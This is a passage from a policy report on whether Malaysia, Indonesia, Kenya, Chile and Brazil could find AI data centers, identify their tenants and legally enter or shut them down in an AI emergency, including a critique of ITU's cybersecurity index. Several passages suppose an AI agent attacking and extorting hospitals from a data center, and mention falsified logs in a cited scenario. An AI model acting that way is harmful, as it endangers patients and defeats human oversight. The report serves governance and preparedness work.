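Critical information infrastructure means computer systems that a law designates as vital and places under special duties. The questionnaire's glossary defines it by the harm its disruption would cause to citizens' health, safety or economic well-being, and gives telephone exchanges and internet exchange points as examples. An AI data center in Johor that serves only customers abroad might not qualify, since an outage would affect few Malaysians. The definition fits sites that a government wants to keep running. In an AI emergency, the government may need to shut down a site because of what is running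 there, and that site may not matter to the local economy.

The audit question used to cover more of the private sector. *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection* (Maloor, 2019) records that the 2017 edition included a question on whether the law required cybersecurity audits for operators of critical infrastructure, many of which are private companies. In the 2024 edition, the legal question on audits covers only central government, ministries and their contractors. Another question is whether audits take place at national level, but a country can answer "yes" without auditing any private data centers.

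The index covers warnings best. Six of the twelve technical questions concern the national CSIRT, and ITU counts a team as fully operational only if it meets seven conditions. These include an approved structure, trained staff, secure premises and working procedures for dealing with partners, but not round-the-clock staffing or legal power over companies. ITU also accepts a team that works only at government level. According to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, some national CSIRTs coordinate the response for everyone in the country while others serve only some groups. A team that serves only ministries may have no contact at a private data center.

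### An invented country in the top tier

A country with every measure on ITU's list would score 100 regardless of the weights, even if none of its officials had the right to enter a private data center. Another country could reach the top tier while lacking several of the measures most closely related to that right.

Suppose a country has no regulation on critical information infrastructure, no agency responsible for protecting it, and no rule requiring private companies to report breaches. It is still preparing cybersecurity lessons for primary schools. It answers "yes" to every other question, including whether its national strategy provides for protecting critical infrastructure. If all questions in a pillar have equal weight, the country scores as follows.

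| Pillar | Scored questions | Marks earned | Pillar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 16 | 14 | 17.50 |
| Technical | 12 | 12 | 20.00 |
| Organizational | 14 | 13 | 18.57 |
| Capacity development | 30 | 29.5 | 19.67 |
| Cooperation | 10 | 10 | 20.00 |
| Total | 82 | 78.5 | 95.74 |

The top tier starts at 95. ITU's real weights are not equal, but the country also reaches the top tier under at least one other reasonable weighting. ITU groups the questions into 20 indicators. Dividing each pillar equally among its indicators, then each indicator equally among its questions, gives a total of about 96.0. The country could still fall into Tier 2 if experts gave critical infrastructure much more weight.

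If the 40-megawatt building were in this country, the CSIRT could take a call about it from abroad but would have no critical-infrastructure agency to pass the call to. The operator would not have been required to report a breach. The index would still place the country in Tier 1, which ITU calls "role-modelling".

### Where the host states stand

| Tier | Score | Countries | Host states and countries courting data centers | For comparison |
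|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 to 100 | 46 | Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia | Singapore, United States, Bangladesh |
| 2 | 85 to under 95 | 29 | Mexico, Uruguay | Canada, Switzerland, Togo |
| 3 | 55 to under 85 | 49 | Chile, Colombia, Paraguay | New Zealand, Ukraine |
| 4 | 20 to under 55 | 56 | Argentina | Liechtenstein |
| 5 | Under 20 | 14 | None | Yemen |

ITU publishes exact totals and pillar scores in its country profiles, but a country's tier alone limits what those scores can be. To reach 95, a country needs at least 15 of the 20 points in every pillar, so Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia have no very weak pillar. A Tier 2 country could have as few as 5 points in one pillar. The total scores of Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia are also within five points of one another, while those of Chile and Colombia could be almost 30 points apart.

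Earlier editions ranked countries, but ITU's member states asked for tiers instead. ITU explains that many scores are so close that small errors in the answers could change the order. The experts also considered giving Tier 1 to the top 10% of countries, about 19, but ITU chose fixed thresholds. 46 countries passed the highest threshold, compared with 30 that would have passed it in the previous edition, from 2021. ITU acknowledges that the top tier may become less informative as more countries reach it.

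### Can the tiers be read as ability?

Global Cybersecurity Index tiers seem to be a poor measure of how well countries handle incidents. Kenya is in a higher tier than Canada and Switzerland, and Indonesia is two tiers above New Zealand, even though Canada, Switzerland and New Zealand are rich countries with established national cybersecurity centers. Ukraine, which has dealt with Russian cyberattacks for years, is in Tier 3 with New Zealand. ITU placed Indonesia in Tier 1 about three months after a ransomware attack crippled a government data center there.

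Canada, Switzerland and New Zealand may lack some of the measures on the list. The capacity-development pillar has nine questions about awareness campaigns, including one on campaigns for older people, and three about cybersecurity in schools and universities. These are sensible measures, but a country could skip several without becoming any worse at stopping an attack.

Federalism can't explain much of the gap, since Germany, Brazil and Malaysia are federations in Tier 1 and New Zealand isn't a federation. It might explain part of it, because ITU collects its answers through national governments, while Canada's provinces and Switzerland's cantons run the schools.

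Missing paperwork could also explain a low tier. A country gets no credit for a measure without evidence, and ITU warns that data collected without a government's help may affect the country's score. A government that cares little about its tier might put little work into the questionnaire. The tier doesn't distinguish between a missing measure and a missing document, so Argentina's place in Tier 4 is also weak evidence that its government couldn't respond.

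Kenya and Indonesia may well have passed the laws and set up the teams they reported, and nothing here suggests that they exaggerated. The comparison shows only that having more of the listed measures does not necessarily make a country better at responding to incidents. It would also be wrong to dismiss the high scores of poorer countries as fake.

### The limits ITU acknowledges, and the case for the index

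According to ITU's 2024 report, the index records whether actions are in place, in progress or absent, but "does not measure the quality of actions". ITU's FAQ adds that the index does not measure how governments apply their laws, and gives "more cybersecure" as an example of how not to describe a high-scoring country.

ITU's staff also ran into more specific problems when they checked the answers:

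- A law in one country may be harder to enforce than a similar law in another.
- Some governments cited general laws, and it was not always clear whether these applied online.
- ITU had no settled definition of an international agreement, which might be a signed treaty or only a joint statement.
- Many national CSIRTs had joined regional drills but had not organized their own.

The checks also turned up international agreements that the countries' own focal points didn't know about. An official who has never heard of an agreement is unlikely to use it when a foreign government calls in an emergency.

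Outsiders can't repeat these checks because ITU keeps the evidence confidential. No government can dispute another's score, and a researcher who doubts a particular "yes" would have to look for the law or agency independently.

The index still seems useful as a record of institutions and laws. ITU reviewed more than 30,000 web addresses and 1,000 PDFs for this edition, according to the web page of its *Global Cybersecurity Index*. Few other sources apply the same questions to almost every country. According to the index's reference model, the yes, partial or no format is meant to keep opinion out of the scoring. Grading the quality of 194 national systems would require far more judgment, and governments would probably contest the results.

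Knowing that an institution exists is also useful, because a foreign company with an urgent warning is much better off with a team to call, even a mediocre one. ITU found 139 countries with a national CSIRT and 55 with none in place or in progress. It also counted 104 countries with critical-infrastructure regulations. For a host state, the index is therefore most useful when read question by question, as a list of institutions to examine more closely.

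Using the total score as a target is riskier. ITU reports that governments are building the index into their national plans, and it helps countries raise their scores by drafting strategies, setting up CSIRTs and running drills. Much of that work is valuable, but a strategy document costs less than a team of inspectors, and only the document earns points. ITU seems aware of the danger, since it concludes by urging governments to put high-impact work ahead of "surface-level documents or campaigns".

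### The age of the data

ITU collected the data in 2023 and 2024, before most of the growth in the host countries. Live data-center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor has grown almost twelvefold since 2023. Even if Malaysia's score had measured its ability to supervise data centers, it would have applied to a much smaller sector. Scores also become outdated when laws change, and Chile's tier may not fully reflect the cybersecurity law it passed in 2024.

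ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection for August to December 2026 and checking until June 2027, with publication tentatively planned for late 2027. Until then, governments and investors will keep citing tiers based on answers from 2023 and 2024.

### Measures built differently

The National Cyber Security Index (NCSI), from Estonia's e-Governance Academy, publishes its evidence. Its *Singapore* page, for example, summarizes the country's 2021 national strategy and explains what the strategy indicator measures. Readers can therefore check the score, which they cannot do with the ITU's confidential files. Singapore ranks 28th on the NCSI with 85 points, against at least 95 on the GCI. The two scales differ, so the gap does not mean that either score is wrong, but it shows how much a country's apparent room for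 improvement depends on which measures an index includes. The NCSI shares one of the GCI's weaknesses, because its strategy indicator also records whether a strategy exists without assessing its quality.

Maturity models examine quality more closely than the GCI does. One is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which is listed alongside the GCI in an overview of national assessment tools on Cybil Portal (2021), an online library for cybersecurity capacity building. Researchers at Oxford developed the model, which places each aspect of a country's cybersecurity at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic". The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank use it in their reports on Latin America, most recently in 2025. The model produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses but no overall rank, so its results can't be compared directly with the GCI's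 tiers. The GCI awards a mark to countries that use such a model to assess themselves, whatever the assessment finds.

SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model, assesses a single CSIRT, so it doesn't rank countries either. Assessors rate more than 40 aspects of the team's work from 0 to 4. An unwritten practice that staff follow gets a 1. A written practice that the head of the team has formally approved gets a 3, and a 4 also requires regular review by someone above the head. The aspects include the team's authority over the organizations it serves and how people can reach it in an emergency.

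A foreign company with an urgent warning would learn more from those two ratings than from a country's GCI tier. But a high rating for authority means only that the team's powers are clearly documented and reviewed. A CSIRT that is only allowed to advise a data center's operator could earn a 4 if that limit is written down and someone senior reviews it regularly.

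## How governments find data centers and learn who uses them

A large data center needs land, a building permit, a substation and cooling equipment, and its owner usually wants a tax incentive. Each of these leaves a record with some public body. But private contracts determine who rents the halls and who runs software on the machines, and the host government may never see them.

In an emergency, officials might have a data center's address and need to know who uses it, or have only a cloud company's name and need the address. Most existing records help officials find the address.

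### The records that a data center leaves

Malaysia has most of the relevant records, though different bodies keep them.

| Record | Who holds it in Malaysia | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land title and planning permission | State land offices and local councils | Plot, owner, size of the building | Tenants and their equipment |
| Environmental and efficiency filings | Federal and state agencies, green-building assessors | Energy and water use | What the machines are doing |
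| Grid connection agreement | Tenaga Nasional, the main utility, and the Energy Commission | Exact site, power contracted and used | How tenants share the power |
| Telecommunications license | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission | Network and cloud companies | Which building holds the servers |
| Tax incentive | Investment agencies MIDA and MDEC | Company, planned spending, promised jobs | Companies that never applied |
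| Customs entry | Royal Malaysian Customs | Importer, goods, declared value | Where the servers go next, and who uses them |
| Satellite image | Commercial suppliers and the space agency | Construction, cooling units, substations | Everything indoors |

Land records are the oldest and least specific of these sources. Malaysia's National Land Code, which governs zoning and land registration, predates data centers (The Conversation, 2025). It divides land into agriculture, building and industry, so a title may show only that a numbered subsidiary owns an industrial plot. The local council's planning file describes the building.

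Efficiency filings are newer and more informative. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), registered data center projects must use a green-building assessment that covers energy and water efficiency from February 2026. One of its measures is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Operators that break their energy and water commitments will also lose their investment incentives, according to The Star's *Data centres must meet efficiency commitments or lose out on incentives* (2026). To enforce that, officials will need readings from operating sites, whereas most permits describe only what a company intends to build.

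The grid connection is probably the best single record for finding a site, because the utility has to know exactly where to deliver the power. But approved supply can far exceed actual use. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) reports the deputy prime minister's statement that Malaysian projects had approval for 12,300 megawatts by August 2026. Data centers had contracted for 2,346 megawatts that month and were using 1,374, according to The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026). The government blames part of the excess on "phantom demand", meaning companies that reserve electricity and water they don't fully use, and it plans to penalize operators that overstate their needs, VNA's *Malaysia tightens oversight of data centres to protect water, power resources* (2026) reports. Metered figures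 are therefore a better starting point for finding running sites, though they would not include a data center that generates all its own power, like the one proposed for Mombasa.

Telecommunications licensing could have given Malaysia a fuller list of its data centers. In 2021 the government planned to license both data centers and cloud companies through the communications regulator. SoyaCincau (2021), a Malaysian technology site, reported industry fears that licensees would have to pay part of their revenue into a rural-connectivity fund and comply with search and seizure orders. The licensing rules that began in 2022 put cloud services under a light class license. Such a license identifies a company selling a service but may not show where its servers are.

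Malaysia's tax files cover most large investors because the country offers several overlapping incentives. Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* lists Malaysia Digital Status, the DESAC scheme of tax allowances and reduced rates, and special tax rates in the Johor-Singapore economic zone. Applicants have to identify themselves and describe their projects. The file may not include tenants that arrive after the building opens.

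Customs entries are the only routine record of the machines themselves. Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country, but the rule doesn't apply to bringing them in for domestic use, TechNode Global notes. The permit files therefore cover declared departures, while arrivals appear only in ordinary import declarations. International tariff codes also group AI servers with other computers, so officials may have to read the descriptions of individual shipments to identify them. In November 2026, the trade ministry had to check with Customs to find out whether chips had been re-exported, Teoh reports.

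### What five countries require

None of the five countries compared here appears to keep a single public register of every data center with its operator and tenants. Malaysia comes closest, through the internal records of its investment agency, MIDA, but official counts of its projects are hard to reconcile. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that 55 of 117 approved data-center projects were operating in November 2026. *Kepesatan pusat data tidak jejas sektor perumahan* (Zakkina Wati Ahmad Tarmizi, 2026) reports 143 approvals between 2021 and mid-2025 alone. Some projects may have lapsed or merged, or the two counts may define a project differently.

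Indonesia registers online services more than data-center buildings. Under a 2020 regulation, private companies that offer online services in the country, including cloud companies, must register with the communications ministry and state where they process and store data. In 2022 the ministry briefly blocked PayPal and the gaming platform Steam for failing to register. The rule covers companies with Indonesian customers better than it covers a foreign tenant that trains its own models in a Batam data hall and offers nothing to the Indonesian public.

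In Kenya, the environmental authority's license identifies the developer and the site. A separate register, under the Data Protection Act of 2019, covers organizations that handle personal data. Banks and phone companies are on it, and a cloud company probably would be too, but whether a tenant handles personal data is a poor guide to whether it has AI chips.

Chile's records are the easiest for outsiders to use, because the environmental assessment service publishes project files online. Google's file for Cerrillos showed that the data center could use 169 liters of water a second, and residents used that figure in their campaign against it. Few governments publish that much detail about a site before construction. As of late 2025, however, Chile had no assessment category for data centers. Projects entered the system for other reasons, often because they stored diesel for backup generators,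 so a site below the thresholds might have no file.

In Brazil, information about data centers is split between state and federal agencies. States issue most environmental licenses, while the federal energy ministry and the national grid operator handle large connections to the transmission grid. In 2025 the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, added a certification requirement for data centers that are part of telecommunications networks. A federal official could probably locate any large site by asking the grid operator, but might have to contact the right state agency to find out about a small one.

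Governments can keep a proper register of data centers. Singapore passed a law in October 2026 that will require licenses for about two-thirds of its 70 data centers, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a common database. The database is meant to track energy and water efficiency, so it doesn't collect the names of end users.

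### From the building to the user

Suppose officials have found the 40-megawatt building in southern Malaysia and need to know who is running a particular program there. The land office can identify the owner, and the utility can identify the operator. Officials then have to ask the operator, the tenant and perhaps a cloud company, whose account holder may be a reseller with customers of its own. They need each answer before they know whom to ask next.

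MIDA can apparently take the first steps quickly. In November 2026 the United States added seven companies, including the Malaysian data center tenant Speedmatrix, to its Entity List, which names organizations that may not receive controlled American technology without a license. The trade ministry then checked MIDA's records and announced that one of the seven, the Indonesian company PT Megaspeed International, neither operated nor rented space in a data center in Malaysia. Tan reports that MIDA also prepared to notify every data center operator in the country and advise them not to host or serve the listed companies.

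So MIDA, although an investment promoter, holds some information about tenants and can reach operators. Its records may be incomplete, so a company missing from them could still be an unreported tenant. They also contain little about customers who rent servers from a tenant. As of November 2026, Malaysian rules did not require data centers to disclose their end users.

A government database of every end user would be out of date within the hour, because a large cloud company has many thousands of customers who start and stop servers by the minute. It would also contain confidential business information that foreign spies would want. A more practical rule would require cloud companies to verify their larger customers and keep the records ready to hand over in an emergency. The government would then need only to know which company to ask and to have the legal power to get an answer.

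### Malaysia's proposed disclosure law

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. People applying to build a data center would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari wanted to make sure that chips under US restrictions came into Malaysia for domestic use, not re-export.

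Officials could compare the number of chips declared at a site with the site's electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* describes this as the law's method for detecting smuggling and identifies two weaknesses: chips vary in how much power they draw, and the plan lacks physical audits. The first is serious because low power use can have several explanations. If a tenant declares 10,000 chips but draws enough power for 6,000, the other 4,000 could be idle, waiting for installation or in another country. The shortfall would justify a visit, but officials couldn't tell from the power data which explanation was right.

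Since the announcement, the government has made progress mostly by advising companies. On November 18 Johari said operators should comply with new US chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and MIDA issued its notice about the blacklisted companies within a week. The government does not appear to have published a draft of the disclosure law by early December.

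A broader Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill is expected to reach the cabinet in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). The economy ministry presented it in October as a response to concerns about energy, water and the benefit to local business. It is unclear whether the chip disclosures will go into that bill or a separate one. If they go into the data center bill, they are unlikely to take effect before 2027.

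As Johari described it, the law would give Malaysia its first systematic count of AI chips by site, a real improvement on import declarations. Several things would remain unknown:

- whether the 55 data centers already operating would have to declare their chips, since Johari spoke of people planning to build;
- which tenant holds the chips, unless the final text adds tenants to the list of disclosures;
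- who the end users are;
- where the chips are a year later, unless operators have to update their declarations;
- what software the chips are running.

These gaps reflect the law's purpose, which is to stop re-exports. For that, a government needs to know whether a chip is still in the country, in Johor for example, but not who is using it. To respond to an emergency, it needs to know the user as well.

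### How many chips fit in an 18-megawatt lease

Consider a tenant that leases 18 megawatts in a larger building. The number of chips it can run depends on how much each one draws, including its share of the server and the cooling:

chips = leased power ÷ (server power per chip × PUE)

Nvidia's specification for its DGX H100 server lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. With a PUE of 1.3, a plausible value for a modern site in a hot climate, each chip needs about 1.66 kilowatts, so the leased capacity can power about 10,900 chips. Nvidia's newer GB200 system draws about 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, or 2.17 kilowatts per chip at the same PUE. The leased capacity can power about 8,300 of these chips.

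Co-location leases often count only the power delivered to the servers, and the operator supplies cooling separately. If this lease does the same, the 18 megawatts would support about 14,100 of the older chips or 10,800 of the newer ones. A fair estimate for the lease is therefore 8,000 to 14,000 chips.

As a check, Epoch AI's figures for DayOne's Nusajaya campus imply that computing power equal to one H100 takes 0.81 kilowatts, including cooling, so 18 megawatts would provide the equivalent of about 22,000 H100s. This is higher than the chip count because a newer chip does the work of roughly two and a half H100s. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for the campus, an 18-megawatt share would be worth about $680 million.

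The lease equals only 1.3% of the 1,374 megawatts that Malaysian data centers were using in August 2026, and 0.8% of the power they had contracted. But the tenant could have 10,000 chips, the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

From outside, an 18-megawatt hall in a 200-megawatt campus is almost impossible to distinguish from its neighbors. The tenants may share a roof, a substation and a cooling plant, and the utility typically meters the site as a whole. Total power use doesn't help much, because a tenant of this size could move in without pushing a site anywhere near its limit. Malaysian data centers left 972 megawatts of contracted power unused in August, 54 times the size of an 18-megawatt lease.

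Identifying a building as a data center doesn't show whether it contains AI chips. The vast majority of Malaysia's operating data centers do not run them, according to *To ban, or not to ban, that is the question for Malaysia*, a commentary in the trade publication W.Media. Some operators probably host AI chips in one hall and a bank's ordinary servers in the next.

The operator can usually tell these halls apart because it bills tenants for their electricity. A rule requiring operators to report every tenant above one megawatt, and to update the list annually, would reveal the 18-megawatt lease at little cost. It would miss anyone running a stolen model on a few racks and would not identify a cloud company's customers. Malaysia's government has already increased its monitoring of chip use in data centers under pressure from Washington, according to a Financial Times report cited by the law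 firm Pinsent Masons.

### What outside researchers can establish

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database shows how much researchers can learn without any legal powers. Epoch AI's researchers start with company announcements, news reports and permits, then find the site in satellite images. Images from different dates show when the land was cleared and when each building went up. The researchers can also make a rough estimate of a data center's power from the number and size of its cooling units, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. If they know the type of chip, often from company statements, they can convert that power into computing capacity.

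This was enough to date the construction at Nusajaya from the first land clearing. Any of the host governments, even a poor one, could find and date its biggest AI sites the same way without a large technical agency. It could also check the results against the utility's meter readings, which Epoch AI generally can't see.

The method works best on the sites a government is most likely to know about already. When the database opened in November 2025, it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, with a focus on the largest sites. A building full of small tenants offers much less to measure. Even at a campus like Nusajaya, satellite images can't identify a tenant, so outsiders depend on leases that companies have announced or journalists have uncovered.

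### If the chips spread out

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could permanently lose the ability to track AI hardware. Tracking is easier for now because chips are concentrated in a few large data centers, but he expects the number elsewhere to grow unless governments intervene. Even if most chips remained easy to find, the rest could be enough for a large, unmonitored training run. Smuggled chips add to the problem because they may lack the formal records that investigators normally follow.

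Barnett thinks the widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. He considers it much easier to track new chips, which come from very few factories, than to find chips that companies have already sold. This is a reason for host states to record chips as they arrive. Malaysia could require a declaration for each new import at modest cost, while a later census would involve contacting every operator and tenant and would depend on the quality of their records.

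Small sites also matter more as AI developers learn to do the same work with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a developer leasing 18 megawatts two years from now could do training that would take 162 megawatts of the same chips today. A reporting threshold that catches every important site now might miss some within a few years.

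Barnett's standard is demanding because he is considering a worldwide halt to AI development in which rival states must be able to verify one another's compliance. A host state dealing with a single incident can tolerate many untracked chips if it can find the ones involved. Malaysia's search would also be easier because its capacity is concentrated in Johor, where the average site had 33 megawatts in 2024. The average in the Klang Valley was under 3 megawatts, so officials there would have had to visit three times as many buildings as in Johor to cover about a quarter as much capacity.

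## Legal powers to enter a data center and order it to stop

Police in Malaysia, Indonesia, Kenya, Chile and Brazil can enter a private data center with a court's approval when they suspect a crime there, and most of these countries make exceptions for urgent cases. Several agencies can demand records without going to court. Powers to stop the computing itself are much rarer, and most of them apply only to companies the government has already designated as critical, apply only to telecommunications licensees, or require a judge's approval.

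This section describes who in each country may enter a data center, who may demand its records, who may order its machines to stop, and whether a court must approve first. The rules described for Indonesia, Chile and Brazil were in force at the end of 2025, unless a later date is given.

### Malaysia

Malaysia's main statute in this area is the *Cyber Security Act 2024*, which took effect on August 26, 2024 (National Cyber Security Agency [NACSA], 2024). NACSA, which is part of the Prime Minister's Department, enforces the act.

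The Act's strongest powers concern records. NACSA's chief executive can, without a court order, send a written notice demanding information relevant to the agency's duties from anyone reasonably believed to hold it, whether or not the government has designated them as critical. The chief executive sets the deadline. People who don't have a document must state where they think it is and who last had it, which helps when a data center's operator knows its tenant but only the tenant knows the customer. A company that complies is also protected from claims under its contracts, so it can't use a confidentiality clause in a lease to justify refusing. Anyone who refuses can be fined up to 200,000 ringgit (about $49,000), imprisoned for up to three years, or both. The fine is trivial for a tenant with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, but prosecutors can also charge the tenant's directors.

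A magistrate can issue a warrant allowing officers to enter premises by day or night, by force if necessary. Officers can enter without one if the delay in getting it would harm the investigation or put evidence at risk. The human rights group ARTICLE 19 objected to this exception when the law was still a bill, arguing in *Malaysia* (2024) that no judge or other independent body would review such searches.

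A search under the 2024 Act must concern an offense under that Act, such as ignoring a notice or selling cybersecurity services without a license. Hacking falls under a different law, the Computer Crimes Act 1997. An AI agent attacking hospitals from the building would not clearly justify a search under the 2024 Act, although an operator's refusal to answer questions about the attack would. A separate section gives officers all the powers they need to investigate a cybersecurity incident, and a court might interpret that section more broadly.

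The police would probably rely on the 1997 law or the criminal procedure code. The Cybercrimes Bill 2026 would replace the 1997 law. The lower house passed it on July 1, but the Senate had not done so by July 29. The bill would let officers search premises and seize computer systems, with or without a warrant depending on the urgency, and compel people to hand over passwords, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026).

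The 2024 Act's nearest equivalent to a stop order is a directive that the chief executive can issue once an investigator has confirmed an incident. It can require any measures necessary to respond, which could presumably include switching servers off, but only designated owners or operators of critical information infrastructure have to obey it. The chief executive's listed duties also include issuing national cybersecurity directives to "any other person", but the Act sets no specific penalty for ignoring one. Officers can seal seized equipment in place if it is too large to move, though it is unclear whether they may turn it off first.

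Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 allows the king, or a minister he authorizes, to suspend a company's license, take temporary control of its network or services, or withdraw them from use. They can do this in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety, without prior court approval. The power applies to licensees, which include network operators and licensed cloud companies but may not include a landlord that only rents out space and electricity.

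Electricity law is less suited to stopping a data center's operations. The Electricity Supply Act 1990 provides for inspections of electrical installations and for disconnection in cases such as meter tampering. If a data center's wiring is safe and its meter is accurate, officials have little basis under the Act for intervening over what its tenants are running.

At the 40-megawatt building in Johor, NACSA could demand the tenants' names the same night. If it ordered the operator to switch off a data hall, the operator would face no clear penalty for refusing unless it were a designated entity. A minister might be able to get the hall switched off by acting against the cloud company's license.

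### Kenya

Kenya's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act* (2018) requires a police officer or other authorized person to apply to a court for a warrant to enter premises and seize data. The Act leaves in place separate powers under police, intelligence and defense laws.

The Kenyan Act defines "seize" to include securing a computer system or making it inaccessible, so officers with a search warrant could effectively stop the machines as well as search them. To get the warrant, they would have to persuade the court that the system contained evidence or data obtained through a crime, and the danger of leaving the system running is not a ground for one.

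Police can serve a notice themselves for traffic data, which shows where a communication came from, where it went and when. The holder must then preserve the data for up to 30 days or disclose enough to identify the companies that carried the communication. For stored data and subscribers' identities, police need a court order. So investigators could trace an attack to a cloud company fairly quickly, but they would need a judge's approval to learn which customer was behind it.

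The Act also created a National Computer and Cybercrimes Co-ordination Committee. After an attack, its director can take "necessary steps to secure any critical infrastructure without reference to the entity" that owns it. These steps could include a shutdown, but the Act doesn't define them, and the power is limited to critical infrastructure. For other systems that have been attacked, the committee can only propose isolation. The isolation clause was also written for victims' computers, but in an AI emergency the government may need to isolate the attacker's.

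The Government of Kenya's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrime (The Critical Information Infrastructure and Cybercrime Management) Regulations* (2024) add procedures for designated sites. An auditor can normally enter after giving 30 days' notice. The director can order an audit at any time if there is an imminent threat, and owners must give authorized people prompt access during an incident. If an owner ignores a directive, the director issues a notice to show cause, hears the owner's side and may then carry it out directly. The owner can appeal to the High Court. This enforcement process is reasonable for a company that neglects its backups, but far too slow for an attack in progress.

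Kenya came closer to an explicit stop order in late 2025. *The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* added section 46A, which lets an authorized person ask a court to order the closure or deactivation of a computer system, even if nobody has been convicted. The system must be in use to promote unlawful activities, terrorism, religious extremism and cultism, or inappropriate sexual content involving a minor. Parliament evidently had websites in mind. An agent that extorts money from hospitals is committing a crime rather than promoting one. A judge might well overlook the difference, but the government's lawyers would have to argue the point while the attack continued.

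The same amendment let the committee order websites and applications blocked without going to court. Human Rights Watch's *Kenya new cybercrime amendments threaten online expression* (2025) listed this power among the law's problematic provisions. The High Court struck the power down on July 2, 2026. Justice Patricia Nyaundi held that it gave an administrative body sweeping censorship powers without adequate safeguards, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026). Section 46A appears to have survived, since Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* entry on the judgment lists only the blocking power and a provision on communications likely to cause suicide as unconstitutional.

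The ruling concerned freedom of expression, so it doesn't directly decide whether an official could shut down servers that are attacking a hospital. But a large data center may host thousands of websites, whose owners could make the same argument if the committee closed the whole building. A Kenyan official who wants an order to hold up in court would therefore be wise to involve a judge.

A further bill, the pending Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, would create an AI Commissioner to carry out audits and monitor systems already in use, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). It would also require providers of high-risk AI to keep records for at least five years, which could help investigators after an incident. The main powers EY describes concern compliance and do not include emergency entry or shutdown.

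### Indonesia

Indonesia's rules cover a wide range of companies but focus on online services. Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires private operators of electronic systems to give the authorities access to their systems and data for supervision and law enforcement. A 2020 ministerial regulation sets a five-day deadline for such requests. Supervising ministries generally do not need a court order, but police requests must meet conditions that depend on the type of data and the seriousness of the crime. Police normally need the district court's permission to search a building, except in urgent cases.

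The sanctions in Regulation 71 range from warnings and fines to suspension and "access termination". In practice, access termination means blocking people in Indonesia from reaching a service while its servers keep running. It might have little effect on a tenant in Batam whose users are all in other countries.

The 2024 amendment to the Electronic Information and Transactions Law might also give the government power to shut down servers. It allows the government to order an operator to adjust its system or take "certain actions" to promote a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. An ambitious minister could interpret "certain actions" to include a stop order, but the phrase is so vague that an operator's lawyers could argue that it does not.

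Two presidential regulations deal with more serious incidents. Regulation 82 of 2022 requires ministries, coordinated by the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN), to identify vital information infrastructure in their sectors, and requires its operators to protect their systems. Regulation 47 of 2023 provides for the president to declare a cyber crisis and for agencies to prepare contingency plans. Neither regulation clearly authorizes the government to order an ordinary private data center to shut down.

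A cybersecurity statute could fill the gap, but Indonesia has struggled to pass one. Parliament dropped a bill in 2019 after critics objected to the powers it would give BSSN, and a newer bill on cybersecurity and resilience was still a draft at the end of 2025.

### Chile

Chile has the most coherent cybersecurity law of the five. Law 21.663, published in April 2024, created a National Cybersecurity Agency (ANCI), which began work in January 2025. The law lists essential services, including digital infrastructure and IT services that companies manage for others. Within those services, ANCI designates "operators of vital importance", which have heavier duties.

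ANCI can require private providers of essential services to hand over information strictly necessary to prevent or manage an incident, and it can check that they comply with the law. If a private company refuses to let the agency into its networks, ANCI appears to need a judge's approval to enter them. Police and prosecutors investigating a crime also normally need a judge's permission to search a building.

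The law is unusual because it relies first on the operator to stop its own computers. An operator of vital importance must act quickly to limit the impact and spread of an incident, including by restricting the use of its systems if necessary. A designated operator that left a dangerous system running would therefore be breaking the law even if no official had told it to stop. ANCI can issue instructions and impose fines of up to 40,000 monthly tax units, about $3 million, for the most serious violations. The operator's duty is useful when officials are slow, but less so when the operator, like the firm with the falsified logs in the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, doesn't know that anything is wrong.

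### Brazil

Brazil has no general cybersecurity statute. Decrees from 2023 and 2025 established a national policy, a committee and a strategy, but under the constitution only a law can impose new obligations on private companies. A bill to create a legal framework for cybersecurity was before the Senate at the end of 2025. A separate AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would allow authorities to suspend an AI system as a penalty, but it was still in the lower house a year later.

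The remaining options are Brazil's telecommunications regulator, Anatel, and the courts. Anatel's certification requirement applies only to data centers that form part of telecommunications networks, so a campus that trains AI models may well fall outside it. Anatel can inspect and penalize the companies it regulates, but the Supreme Federal Court ruled in 2021 that the agency could not carry out searches and seizures on its own authority.

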